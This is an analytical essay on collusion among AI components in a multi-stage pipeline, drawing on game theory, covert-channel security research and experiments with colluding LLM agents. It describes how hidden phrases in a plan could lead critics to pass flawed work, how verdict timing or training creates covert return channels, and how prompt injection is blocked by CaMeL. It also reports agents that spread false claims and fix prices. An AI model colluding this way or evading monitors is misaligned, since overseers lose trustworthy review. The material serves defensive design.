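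*Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited*, a 1996 working paper, compares common p-belief with iterated p-belief, in which everyone p-believes A, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes A, and so on, with each level taken separately. Common p-belief implies iterated p-belief, but the reverse fails whenever p is below 1. For any r and p with 1/2 < r ≤ p < 1, some events are iterated p-belief almost all the time but never common r-belief. Two components that need to rely on each other must therefore be confident about a single event that includes the other's confidence, because high confidence at every separate level is not enough.

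### Sorting the 21 pairs

To agree on something, two components need to influence each other, so the 42 ordered pairs matter less here than the 21 unordered ones. The table sorts the unordered pairs by their paths in three versions of the example: the original pipeline, one with an extra link from J back to P1, and one with a log that every component writes and reads.

| Relation between two components | Pipeline | With a link from J to P1 | With a shared log | What it permits |
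|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths in both directions | 0 | 6 | 21 | Negotiation: an offer, an answer and a check on what followed |
| A path in one direction | 17 | 14 | 0 | Instruction: a request or signal without a reply |
| No path, but a common source among the seven | 1 | 0 | 0 | Acting on a shared signal |
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 0 | Nothing beyond shared inputs from outside and shared training |

In the pipeline, C1 and C2 are the only pair that share a common source but have no path between them, since both read all three proposers. No two proposers have a path between them or a common source among the components, though all three receive the user's request.

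A designer might add the link from J to P1 so that P1 can revise a rejected plan, but this one link also closes a loop through both critics. P1, C1, C2 and J can then all reach each other, which gives six mutual pairs. C1 and C2, for instance, can now negotiate by exchanging messages through J and P1. P2 and P3 each gain a one-way path to P1, and they are the only pair left without any path between them.

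One component can inform another only if a path connects them, but a path is not always enough. Of the 17 one-way pairs in the pipeline, 9 have a direct link and 8 are connected only through at least one other component. P1 can reach E only through a critic and J. A phrase hidden in P1's plan may be lost if J writes the instructions to E in its own words, but if J copies the plan into them, it passes the phrase on without colluding. A critic that forwards a plan unchanged also passes on hidden phrases, so P1 could reach a colluding J through two honest critics.

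### What a shared signal can achieve

Components that know enough to collude will do so only if each does better by going along. Game theorists usually start from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, showed that private signals can let players reach outcomes that no Nash equilibrium gives. Forges and Ray (2024), reviewing the paper on its fiftieth anniversary, present one of his examples. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

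| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| Centre | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The best Nash equilibrium gives each player 14/3, or about 4.67. Suppose a device then picks A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it picked A, and player 2 learns only whether it picked C. Player 1 plays Bottom on A and Top otherwise, while player 2 plays Right on C and Left otherwise. The payoffs are (7, 2) on A, (6, 6) on B and (2, 7) on C, for an average of 5 each.

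Neither player wants to deviate. If player 1 hears that the device did not pick A, then B and C are equally likely. Top has an expected payoff of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, compared with 3.5 for Bottom and 1.5 for Centre. The players have exchanged no messages, and the device neither rewards nor punishes them. This arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, and C1 and C2 could use one, with P1's plan as the device.

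How much a shared signal helps the players depends on the payoffs. Forges and Ray note that in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, a shared signal cannot raise both payoffs above the Nash level. This supports Drexler's preference for opposed objectives. Yudkowsky's demand for exactly opposite goals matters because this result covers zero-sum games and need not hold for games that only resemble them.

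Committing in advance to follow a signal can help players even where a correlated equilibrium would not. Forges and Ray describe a game, due to Moulin and Vial, in which the only correlated equilibrium pays each player 3. If each player can choose in advance to let a correlation device act on its behalf, both do so and receive 4 on average. A component that follows a signal out of trained habit, even when it would gain by ignoring it, resembles a player who has made this choice.

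### Coalitions and connected groups

Roger Myerson brought communication graphs into the theory of coalitions in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977). A game of this kind gives each coalition S a value v(S), the total that its members can secure by cooperating. As *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018), a review, explains, Myerson assumes that players can cooperate only if they communicate, either directly or through intermediaries. The graph therefore replaces v(S) with

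v_G(S) = Σ v(T), summed over the connected pieces T of S.

*Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* (2026) applies this to political parties. In one example with four parties, links join party 1 to party 2 and party 3 to party 4. Party 1 holds a quarter of the votes, which is worth nothing alone, and party 1 adds value to a coalition only if party 2 is already in it.

Under this rule, C1 and C2 in the pipeline can achieve as a pair only what each could do alone, because they have no link. Adding P1 connects them, so P1, C1 and C2 count as one group that can act together. The designer can't break up this group by cutting the link from P1 to C2, because C2 needs that link to review P1's plan.

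The test is sometimes wrong when links run one way, because Myerson's links are undirected. Under the test, P1 and C1 can bargain, although P1 can only instruct C1. P1 and J count as disconnected unless a critic joins them, although an honest critic may unknowingly carry P1's signal to J. C1 and C2 count as unable to coordinate, although Aumann's example shows what two players can do with a signal from outside their coalition. The rule best fits two-way negotiation, which the pipeline excludes.

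### Punishment requires seeing who defected

Folk theorems, which Myerson's textbook *Game theory* (1997) covers, show how repeated interaction can sustain cooperation that a single encounter would not. The cooperation usually depends on a threat to stop cooperating with anyone who breaks the arrangement, so somebody has to notice the breach.

Christiano's cookie truce, in which a breach pays 2 instead of 1 on the day but ends all later gains, shows how much this matters. Suppose that the other agent notices a breach only with probability q, and that the truce continues if it doesn't. Keeping the truce is at least as good as breaking it once when

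1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2 + (1 − q) × δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q),

where δ is again the agent's discount factor. With certain detection the condition is δ ≥ 1/2, as before. With a 50% chance of detection it is δ ≥ 2/3. With no detection, δ would have to be at least 1, so no agent that discounts the future at all keeps the truce.

Without memory or some other hidden channel, neither critic in the pipeline can detect whether the other kept to an arrangement. C1 doesn't receive C2's critique or J's decision. J reads both critiques but has no path back to either critic.

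Downstream components can still watch those upstream. If C1 remembers earlier tasks, it could object more often to P1's plans after P1 breaks an arrangement. P1 would never see the objections, so it couldn't learn from them within the system. The threat would influence P1 only if P1 already expected it, or if the developers later trained P1 on how often J accepted its plans. Drexler recommends using fixed models with no history, which would remove both C1's memory and this later training.

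### Two, three and four critics with a flawed plan

The following case puts beliefs and payoffs together. A flawed plan reaches several critics, and J drops any plan to which a critic objects. Passing the plan pays a critic 1 if every critic passes it and costs 9 if any critic flags it. A critic that flags the plan gets 0. If s is the probability that all the other critics pass the plan, the expected value of passing it is

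1 × s − 9 × (1 − s) = 10s − 9.

This expected value is positive only when s is above 0.9, so each critic needs more than 90% confidence that all the others will pass the plan. If there are two critics and one has no idea what the other will do, s is 50% and the expected value is −4, so flagging is better. If every critic chooses its best response, they can all pass the plan only when it is common 0.9-belief among them that they will all do so.

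Now P1 puts a familiar phrase in the plan, and each critic independently follows the signal with a probability of 95%. With two critics, passing the plan is worth 10 × 0.95 − 9 = +0.5. With three, both of the others must follow the signal, so s is 0.95² = 0.9025 and the value falls to about +0.03. With four, s is 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 and the value is about −0.43. Adding the fourth critic therefore gives every critic an expected loss from the scheme, without changing any link between the existing components.

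If the critics are copies that always respond alike, adding more of them gives no protection, and the expected payoff from passing the plan stays at +0.5. The result also depends on the penalty for a failed attempt. If it were 99 instead of 9, each critic would need 99% confidence, and even two critics with a 95% signal would expect a payoff of −4. If it were only 1, any confidence above 50% would be enough, and four independent critics would again gain from going along.

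An extra link can undo the protection without closing any loop. Suppose C1 reviews first and a one-way link shows its decision to C2. If C1 has passed the plan, C2 can pass it without risk, earning 1 instead of the 0 it would earn by flagging. C1 can foresee this, so it passes the plan if it is at least 90% sure that C2 will act on its own payoff. They need no phrase, prior arrangement or reply. The same reasoning extends to a chain of any number of critics in which each sees all earlier decisions, although C1 must then be confident about every critic after it. The ban on backflow allows the link from C1 to C2, so only the rule against unneeded links excludes it.

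In the pipeline without that link, the critics can't ask each other for assurances, and neither can find out afterwards whether the other kept its side of an agreement. One-way flow therefore blocks bargaining within the task and enforcement between the critics, but P1 can still instruct a critic that is already willing to comply. The 95% in this example comes from habits the critics had before the task began, and P1 needs only its ordinary link to each critic to use them.

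## How one-way links are built, and how information still flows back

The pipeline limits bargaining and enforcement only if no information flows back. Computer-security researchers have tried to build one-way systems since the early 1970s, mostly to protect secrets. They often assume that programs on both sides of a barrier are working together to get information across it, so much of their work also applies to components that might collude.

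### The confinement problem

Much of this work starts from a problem in Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a service, a program that someone else owns and the customer does not trust. The confinement problem is to run the service so that it can send the data only to the customer.

The service could leak the data in obvious ways, such as writing it into its owner's files, sending the owner a message, or remembering it until the owner next calls the service. It could also use channels that look harmless. The owner must see the bill, so the service can encode data in it. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". The service can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can detect the changes in speed. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning one that nobody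 intended for carrying information. Such a channel may be very slow, but with suitable coding it can carry a message as long as the service has some effect on the machine, however small.

Under Lampson's rules, a confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. If it calls another untrusted program, the customer must confine that program too. The customer must also control whatever the service puts into the remaining channels, which Lampson called masking. For example, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list. Where masking takes too many resources, the customer can limit how much information each channel carries.

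These rules work only for channels that somebody has identified. Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. A designer can therefore only estimate the effective graph.

### From security levels to noninterference

Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) gave a mathematical model of a secure computer. *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, by Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, sums up the model's policy as "no read up, no write down". A program with a low clearance can't read a secret file, and a program with a high clearance can't write to a less secret one, because it could copy secrets to a place where programs with a lower clearance can read them.

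Suppose a designer puts the proposers at level 1, the critics at level 2, the judge at level 3 and the executor at level 4. The two rules then block every backward link but permit all other links, so security levels enforce the ban on backflow but not the ban on unneeded links.

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) replaced levels with a more flexible set of classes, where A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. The classes form a lattice, in which any two classes have a lowest class that both can flow into. In one example, information can carry the labels "medical", "financial" and "criminal". A result computed from medical and financial records may flow only to places that carry at least those two labels.

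In a lattice, if A → B and B → C, then A → C. Allowing P1 → C1 and C1 → J therefore also allows P1 → J. If A → B and B → A, then A and B are the same class, because anything in one can move to the other. The extra link from J to P1, which closed a loop through both critics, would merge P1, C1, C2 and J into a single class.

Denning also showed that not taking an action can convey information. For example, if b starts at 1 and a program runs the instruction "if a = 0, set b to 0", anyone who reads b afterwards can tell whether a was 0, even if the program never changed b. Likewise, if J writes to P1 only after rejecting a plan, P1 can learn from J's silence that J accepted the plan.

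Her model covers flows through files, messages and similar operations, but leaves out covert channels. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a definition that doesn't depend on how the information travels. A group of users G does not interfere with a group G′ if, for every sequence of commands w and every user u in G′,

what u sees after w = what u sees after w with all of G's commands deleted.

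C1 does not interfere with P1 if deleting everything C1 does would not change what P1 receives, for any input to the pipeline. This definition assumes a machine without randomness. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the natural comparison for them is between the probabilities of what P1 receives with and without C1's actions.

Noninterference is a strict standard, since even a return channel of one bit a year would violate it. But it applies only to what the model of the machine includes. Goguen and Meseguer don't address what users infer from information they are allowed to have, or what they learn outside the system. Even if C1 could predict P1's behaviour perfectly because both had the same training, the pipeline would still satisfy the definition.

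The ban on unneeded links requires a different policy. P1 should affect E, but only through a critic and then the judge. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) studies such policies, using a directed graph to show which direct flows are allowed. In its main example, a device encrypts messages before they enter a network. Each message's body goes through an encryption unit, while the address bypasses it so that the network can read it. Nothing may pass directly from the unencrypted side to the network side.

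In the pipeline, the equivalent test is that P1's action may affect J only if a critic acts in between. This describes a minimally connected graph more precisely than security levels can. However, the policy doesn't specify what the intermediate components must do, which Rushby treats as a separate problem, so a critic that forwards every plan unchanged still satisfies it. Permitted messages can also carry hidden content.

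### Data diodes and the pump

A designer can enforce a one-way link physically with a data diode, which the US standards agency NIST defines in its glossary entry *Data Diode* as a device that lets data travel in only one direction. NIST also calls it a "unidirectional gateway", and its entry for that term describes a combination of hardware and software. The hardware is physically unable to send anything back to the source network. The software copies databases and imitates the servers that ordinary programs communicate with. A program on the sending side can then get the replies it needs from the imitation server, which receives no information from the far side.

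The sender on a strictly one-way link can't find out whether a message arrived. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) considers a less secret computer, Low, that sends messages to a more secret one, High. If High crashes or falls behind, Low may delete messages that High has not read. To deliver reliably, Low must keep a copy of each message until High acknowledges it, but the acknowledgement is a signal from High to Low. Even if it contains no text, High can pass information to Low by choosing when to send it.

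Kang and Moskowitz calculated how much this timing can carry. Let δ be the shortest possible time to an acknowledgement. Suppose High signals 0 by taking δ and 1 by taking 2δ. If N(k) is the number of different sequences of 0s and 1s that take a total time k, then

N(k) = N(k − δ) + N(k − 2δ),

because each sequence ends in either a 0 or a 1. These are Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 for each extra δ. The capacity is therefore log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bits per δ, or up to 1 bit per δ if High can use many different delays. If δ is 10 milliseconds, this comes to between 69 and 100 bits a second.

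To limit this channel, Kang and Moskowitz designed a trusted device, the Pump, that sits between the two computers. It stores each message in a buffer and sends Low the acknowledgement itself, so High can no longer reply to Low directly. According to Ogurtsov and colleagues, the Pump times its acknowledgements by High's average speed over many recent messages and adds a random delay. High must then change its speed for a long time before Low can notice, which reduces the return channel but doesn't remove it. Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck report in *The Pump* that the Naval Research Laboratory built the device.

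Ogurtsov and colleagues measured the return channel on a simpler gateway, which stores and forwards messages without averaging or randomising the timing of its acknowledgements. Each acknowledgement carried only about 0.1 bits, because much of the timing was unreadable. But one arrived about every 3 milliseconds, so the channel carried about 33 bits a second. They proposed a modified Pump that lets an operator set an exact limit on the return channel. The version with the smallest buffer ran at 40% of the simple gateway's speed, and versions with larger buffers ran at 90% or 100%. Only one of the designs they compared had no covert channel, and it sent no acknowledgements and was unreliable.

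An AI pipeline can avoid some of this conflict by having a trusted program call P1, collect its plan and pass it to the critics. That program can keep a copy of the plan and handle failed deliveries, so P1 needs no acknowledgement. People are still tempted to send a signal back to P1 because they want to improve rejected plans.

### How much a few verdicts can carry

Suppose that J's verdicts on 1,000 plans reach P1, each as a single "accept" or "reject". Two possible values make one bit, so the verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits. They reach that maximum only if J rejects half of the plans in an unpredictable pattern, which would probably attract attention. If J rejects 5% of them, independently of one another, each verdict carries on average

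−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits,

or about 286 bits for all 1,000. At a rejection rate of 1%, the total is still about 81 bits.

J needs only 10 bits (log₂ 1,024) to pick one plan from a list of 1,024. At the 5% rejection rate, this takes about 35 verdicts, so 1,000 verdicts are enough for 28 such choices. The gateway that Ogurtsov and colleagues measured could carry 10 bits in about a third of a second.

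However, P1 and J must already share the list. If J had to spell out something new, 286 bits would hold only about 36 characters of text at eight bits each. A small return channel is therefore most useful to components that already have much in common, such as copies of one model.

These figures are upper limits, because they assume J chooses its verdicts only to send a message. A judge that also has to appear competent can choose freely only when a plan is borderline. If 100 of the 1,000 plans are borderline, J can send at most 100 bits without making an obviously wrong decision, which is still enough for ten choices from the list.

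A designer can shrink the channel much further by passing back only the total number of rejections. There are 1,001 possible totals, so the total carries slightly less than 10 bits even if J can choose any of them. With independent rejections at a rate of 5%, it carries about 5 bits. But P1's developers would no longer know which plans failed, and they would need to know that to correct its mistakes.

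### Loops across tasks

The declared graph has no link from J to P1, but it describes only one task. Information can still return in a later task, as a graph unrolled over time makes visible. It gives each component a separate node for each task. With P2, P3 and C2 left out for simplicity, two tasks look like this:

```
Task 1:   P1 ----> C1 ----> J ----> E
                            |
           +----------------+
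           |   stored memory, or training on verdicts
           v
Task 2:   P1 ----> C1 ----> J ----> E
```

Every arrow points forward in time, so the unrolled graph has no loop. The graphs of Liu and colleagues likewise represent an argument between two agents without a loop. But P1 in task 1 and P1 in task 2 are the same component, so merging the two rows turns the arrow between them into a link from J back to P1. A designer who inspected each task separately would find no backflow in either.

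With this link, P1 can make an offer in one task and receive the answer in the next. If both sides can keep track of earlier messages, a five-message exchange that starts with P1 takes three tasks. The link therefore makes negotiation possible, though slower than with an ordinary return link.

Stored memory is the simplest way for this to happen and the first leak on Lampson's list. A model with fixed weights that starts every call with an empty history satisfies his rule that a confined program must be memoryless. It no longer does once it has notes or a searchable record from past tasks.

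Retries can send information from J back to P1 within a single task. If the controlling program runs P1 again after a rejection and includes J's reasons, P1 receives J's own words. If the program leaves out the reasons, P1 receives only the fact that its output was rejected. If P1 starts afresh with exactly the same input, no information from J reaches it, but it also can't correct the fault.

If P1 needs a record of its earlier attempts to avoid repeating them, the designer can use masking, where the controlling program always requests three plans, whatever J decides about the first. P1 could then infer nothing about J's decisions from the number of requests. But if J rejects 5% of plans, retrying only when necessary takes about 1.05 plans per task, so masking nearly triples P1's work.

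Training can create a loop even if P1 never sees a verdict. Suppose 1% of P1's plans contain a certain phrase, and J accepts every plan with the phrase but only half of the others. The developers train P1 to match the mix of plans J accepted, then repeat the process. Each round doubles the odds of the phrase, from 1:99 to 2:99 and then 4:99. After seven rounds about 56% of P1's plans contain it, and after ten rounds about 91% do.

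Neither component in this idealised calculation needs to remember a task or have any prior agreement. If the phrase makes J overlook serious flaws, training has produced collusion through a habit J already had. Christiano's guarantee is only that training pushes a component towards a better score. It offers no protection here, because J supplies the scores.

Clearing memory between tasks (a reset) and leaving a model's weights unchanged (freezing it) remove different routes back to P1:

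| Route back to P1 | Reset between tasks | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| P1's own notes or history | Removes it | No effect |
| Shared log, cache or code repository | Removes it only if the reset also clears the store | No effect |
| Retry within a task | No effect | No effect |
| Training P1 on J's verdicts | No effect | Removes it |
| Developers who rewrite P1's instructions after reading the results | No effect | No effect |

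Developers would have good reasons to keep some of these routes, since the system also improves through them. Freezing a model lasts only until the developers replace it. If they train the next version on records of the old system's work, information flows back again, but more slowly. Neither measure removes a code phrase or other habit that the components learned before the first task.

### Information-flow control for language-model agents

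Since 2025, researchers have applied these ideas to language-model agents to counter a different threat, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other data that an agent will read. One defence is CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL works and builds on it.

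A privileged model receives only the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program to carry it out. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts the values the program needs, but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the extracted values itself, so instructions hidden in the data can't reach the privileged model.

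This separation protects the plan but not the values in it. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes, and an attacker has added a false address to the notes. The plan remains the same, but the report goes to the attacker. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks these labels before every tool call. If the attacker isn't one of the report's permitted readers, the interpreter blocks the message. *CaMeLoT* traces this layer partly to Goguen and Meseguer's work, and the labels also resemble Denning's classes.

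*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with "comparable task performance". But the design is awkward for tasks whose next step depends on what a document contains, because the privileged model writes the program without seeing the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says CaMeL balances security and usefulness well, and predicts that its drawbacks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

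*Can CaMeLs Talk?* also extends the design to multi-agent systems. In one of its examples, injected text reaches both an agent that queries a database and the orchestrator above it. Each receives the text as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted data and prevents it from changing what either agent does next.

Collusion is a harder problem for this design because CaMeL trusts the model that writes the plan. If that model were colluding, the interpreter's rules would still prevent it from sending a file to anyone not permitted to read it, but it could write a harmful program that broke none of those rules.

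In the seven-component system, a similar interpreter could prevent text in P1's plan from making J skip the critics, but it couldn't detect whether C1 had reviewed the plan honestly. The label on C1's review would be accurate about the review's source and permitted readers even if C1 had dropped its objections. Lampson likewise distinguished a service that leaks data from one that doesn't do its job properly. He offered rules against leaks but saw no general technical solution for bad work short of certifying the program itself.

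## Experiments that give AI agents a channel to collude or take it away

Since 2025, researchers have given language-model agents a communication channel, or removed one, and compared the results to test whether the agents would use it to collude. Information-flow rules can't answer that question, because they only limit where data can go. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these tests, which used teams of agents that are supposed to cooperate.

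### Tasks with a known best outcome

In one of their three environments, the agents act for software engineers who must divide up tickets, which are small pieces of work. Each agent knows its own skills, free hours and costs, and can claim one ticket or none. The agents take turns to talk for several rounds, then each makes a single choice. In outline, the team's score is

score = bonus for tickets claimed + bonus for their priority − costs − penalty for duplicate claims.

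The other two environments involve scheduling hospital patients and meetings. Because each score is an explicit formula, the researchers can calculate the best possible result. They can also calculate what would have happened if one agent had chosen differently, without running the agents again.

The team's overall regret is the gap between the best possible score and the one it achieved. Each agent also has its own regret:

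regret of agent i = best reward i could have had by changing only its own choice − reward i received.

Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. Suppose the two agents in a coalition have regrets of 1 and 3, and the four agents outside it have regrets of 4, 5, 5 and 6. The averages are 2 and 5, so the coalition advantage is 3. A positive value means that the coalition came closer to its best available choices than the others did. A coalition can gain this advantage without harming the team's task, and that would not be collusion.

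The language model GPT-5.4 also scores the conversations from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (clear collusion that is central to the discussion). Nakamura and colleagues average its scores over three differently worded questions. To check these scores, three people rated 36 transcripts. The model's scores matched the consensus of two raters about as well as the third rater's did, but the raters agreed only moderately on whether agents were planning to manipulate others.

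### Eleven of 19 models

In the main experiment, all the agents shared one public channel. The researchers then added a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, without changing the agents' instructions or hinting at collusion. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested (57.89%). When the researchers also told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models (78.95%).

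If the channel had no effect, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall. In 19 tosses of a fair coin, the probability of at least 11 heads is 0.32, so the first result is close to what chance would produce. The probability of at least 15 heads is about 0.01, so the second is hard to explain by chance. This calculation assumes the models are independent, which they may not be, since some come from the same developer and all faced the same random problems.

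The paper's statistical tests lead to the same conclusion about the first result. On average, the private channel raised coalition advantage by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to +1.19 and a one-sided p-value of 0.25. The interval is too wide to show that the channel was harmless. The tests don't cover the agents told to maximise their joint reward.

Nakamura and colleagues also ran one model, GPT-4.1-mini, on 50 random problems instead of 10. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But they chose this model because it had already shown a large rise, and they call the result exploratory. If the 50 problems include the original 10, the estimate is probably too high.

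The judge's scores rose by an average of 0.51 points, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, and this rise was more reliable than the rise in coalition advantage. The paper draws two conflicting conclusions from these measures. Its main results emphasise hidden collusion, because 11 models gained an advantage but only two had a rise of at least one point in the judge's score. Its appendix describes attempted collusion, meaning suspicious talk without a reliable gain. The appendix's conclusion is better supported, because the main results count any rise in advantage, however small, but ignore rises of less than one point in the judge's score.

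Even the rise in suspicious talk may be mostly innocent. On one of the judge's questions, coordination that could be normal cooperation scores a 2. Nakamura and colleagues reproduce a private message from an uninstructed pair in which one agent claims a high-priority task that suits its skills, suggests what its partner might take, and proposes that they avoid duplicates, all of which would help the whole team.

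### Secrecy, extra capacity and a missing comparison

The private channel gives two agents both secrecy and more opportunity to talk. They could use the extra messages to agree on who takes which ticket, which could improve both agents' choices even if they hid nothing important. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of being able to communicate more. A suitable control would give the same two agents the same number of extra messages on a channel that everyone can read.

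The main experiment doesn't test how agents that already have a collusive goal behave without a private channel, which someone designing a communication graph also needs to know. All the agents told to favour their coalition had the channel, so the comparison between 11 models and 15 measures the effect of the instruction. It doesn't show how much collusion would have remained without the channel.

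In a test of auditing, exposing collusive private messages reduced the coalition advantage of instructed GPT-5.4-mini agents from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 paired runs (the confidence interval for the reduction was 0.71 to 6.06). This is some indirect evidence that secrecy helps agents that have a reason to collude, although other agents may also have used the exposed messages to protect themselves.

### Plans that agents did not carry out

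Some agents used their messages to plan collusion but then chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A plan might fail because the agents coordinate badly, other agents have already taken the best options, or a safeguard prevents it.

They tested the second explanation on colluding agents running on the model Kimi K2. When the colluders chose first, they still gained little, even though better choices were available. Instructions to deceive and manipulate the other agents gave them a smaller advantage than a simple instruction to maximise the coalition's reward.

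These agents had a channel and used it badly, so the lack of a channel was not the main obstacle to their collusion. Because a more capable model might carry out the same plan, an agent's failure to do so is not a reason to leave the channel in place.

### Agents that control what others need

The hospital environment has department agents and one provisioner agent, which can move supplies between hospitals. The researchers gave coalitions different harmful goals and compared coalitions that included the provisioner with coalitions of only department agents.

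Some coalitions had to benefit themselves without changing the hospitals' total performance. Those that included the provisioner had an average regret of 0.02 to 0.08 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 for those made up of departments alone. Overall regret stayed near its normal level in both cases, so someone who checked only total performance could have missed a successful coalition.

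Other coalitions had to damage the system even when doing so hurt them. Those that included the provisioner raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. Departments that ran on GPT models reached 0.13 to 0.20, while those on Kimi K2 reached only 0.07. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that agents with this much leverage need closer monitoring.

J has similar leverage in the seven-component pipeline, because every plan must pass through it and E acts on its instructions. Removing links between the other components doesn't reduce J's power and can increase it, because a minimally connected graph leaves E with no other source of information about the plans.

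### False claims on complete, path, star and random networks

Nakamura and colleagues also varied the public network through which all the agents communicate, using a complete graph, a path (a line of agents), a star and three kinds of random graph. In the meeting environment, colluding agents spread a false claim that someone was unavailable all week.

In one version, each colluder made a claim about a different victim. Belief in the claims often stayed low on the complete and star networks, where any two agents are at most two links apart. An honest agent that hears a claim about a colleague can compare it with nearby agents' reports and reject it if they conflict. On a line of six agents, the two ends are five links apart, so information that would expose the lie may need to pass through several other agents, including a colluder.

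Short paths gave less protection when all the colluders repeated the same claim about one victim. On most networks, belief in the claim then rose roughly in proportion to the number of colluders. Repeating one claim spread false belief more effectively than making claims about different victims, but it lowered the team's score less, because a false belief about one person affects only part of a schedule.

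The public networks restrict what colluders can do to other agents more than they restrict the colluders' contact with each other. In a separate comparison of networks, the researchers gave the two coalition members a private channel whatever the shape of the public network. The complete graph had lower regret and was less susceptible to collusion through this channel. One possible reason is that a private channel adds less when everyone can already talk to everyone. If so, a designer who removes most of the declared links but overlooks one hidden channel could give the pair using it a larger advantage over the other agents.

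The results for persuasion are less clear. The researchers gave colluders three tactics: presenting a bad choice as helpful, claiming authority, and offering to trade favours. They tried each tactic with three models on a star, a complete graph and a random graph. They concluded that persuasion generally lowers the coalition's regret, but in the averages they report, it did so in 13 of 27 comparisons. Regret fell in seven of nine comparisons on the star and three of nine on each of the other two graphs. In the worst cases, it rose to more than 2.6 times its original value because the colluders converged on the same task.

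Even the pattern on the star may have another explanation. For all three models, the colluders' regret was higher on the star than on the other networks before they used any tactic, so they had more room to improve. Such differences could also be due to chance, since each condition had only five random problems.

The results on false claims show that honest agents also need links, so removing them has a drawback. Nakamura and colleagues recommend preserving paths that let agents cross-check each other. A designer who counts cross-checking as part of the task could keep these paths without breaking the rule against unneeded links, but in the seven-component pipeline a link between C1 and C2 would also help the two critics collude.

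A shared record that no agent can alter might avoid this trade-off. When all agents could see a reliable record of the victim's availability, acceptance of the false claim fell from eight of 40 cases to none. The record carries no messages between agents, so it is compatible with all three rules. But it works only for facts that someone can establish in advance, which rarely include the quality of a new plan.

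### Sellers who can message each other

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that have a financial reason to collude. Five sellers and five buyers trade an unspecified metal for 30 rounds. Each unit costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers take $90 as the competitive price. In each round, the auction matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair trades at the midpoint of its bid and ask.

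Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions in each of two conditions, with GPT-4.1 as the model for every agent. In the first condition, every seller could send a message each round to all the other sellers, who received it before the next round. In the second, sellers could not exchange messages.

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| 95% interval for price | $88.06 to $92.87 | $86.18 to $89.69 |
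| Sellers' total profit | $450.60 | $612.82 |
| 95% interval for profit | $380.92 to $521.33 | $385.01 to $919.44 |

The sellers who could message each other coordinated significantly more, according to a language model that read their private reasoning but not their messages. They also asked for higher and increasingly similar prices. The evidence from actual trades is weaker. The average trade price was $2.81 higher with messages, but the confidence intervals overlap. Based on a rough calculation from those intervals, the difference is about 1.85 standard errors, slightly below the 1.96 needed for significance at the conventional 5% level.

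Messaging did not increase the sellers' total profit. Dividing total profit by the average margin gives roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers who could message each other apparently held out for higher prices and lost sales. Buyers were still worse off, because they paid more and bought less. Collusion can therefore harm others even when the colluders gain nothing, and a safeguard that checks only for unusual profits would miss it.

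The sellers without messages could still see all current asks, recent asks and past trades, so each price was also a public signal. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), for example, agents communicate only through the prices they set.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested limiting the length of sellers' messages. An overseer read the messages, and the sellers knew they could lose their licences for colluding. If the overseer found strong evidence of collusion, every seller's messages were limited to five characters from then on. The average trade price fell to $86.24. Some sellers still tried to coordinate with messages such as "wait" or a downward arrow.

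This test combines a warning, monitoring and a cut in capacity, so it can't show which of them lowered the price. The warning probably contributed, since the price was slightly lower than in the sessions with no messages.

In this market, pressure to make money had a larger effect on prices than messages did. When the chief executive threatened in a note to decommission sellers that failed to keep healthy margins, the average price was $96.26. It was still $96.16 after the overseer was added and messages were limited to a few characters.

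### A private channel compared with a shared hint

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) distinguishes two ways of coordinating. In a four-player game, two players could have either a private channel or a secret hint that both received. The hint is a common source, because it gives both players the same advice without letting them exchange messages.

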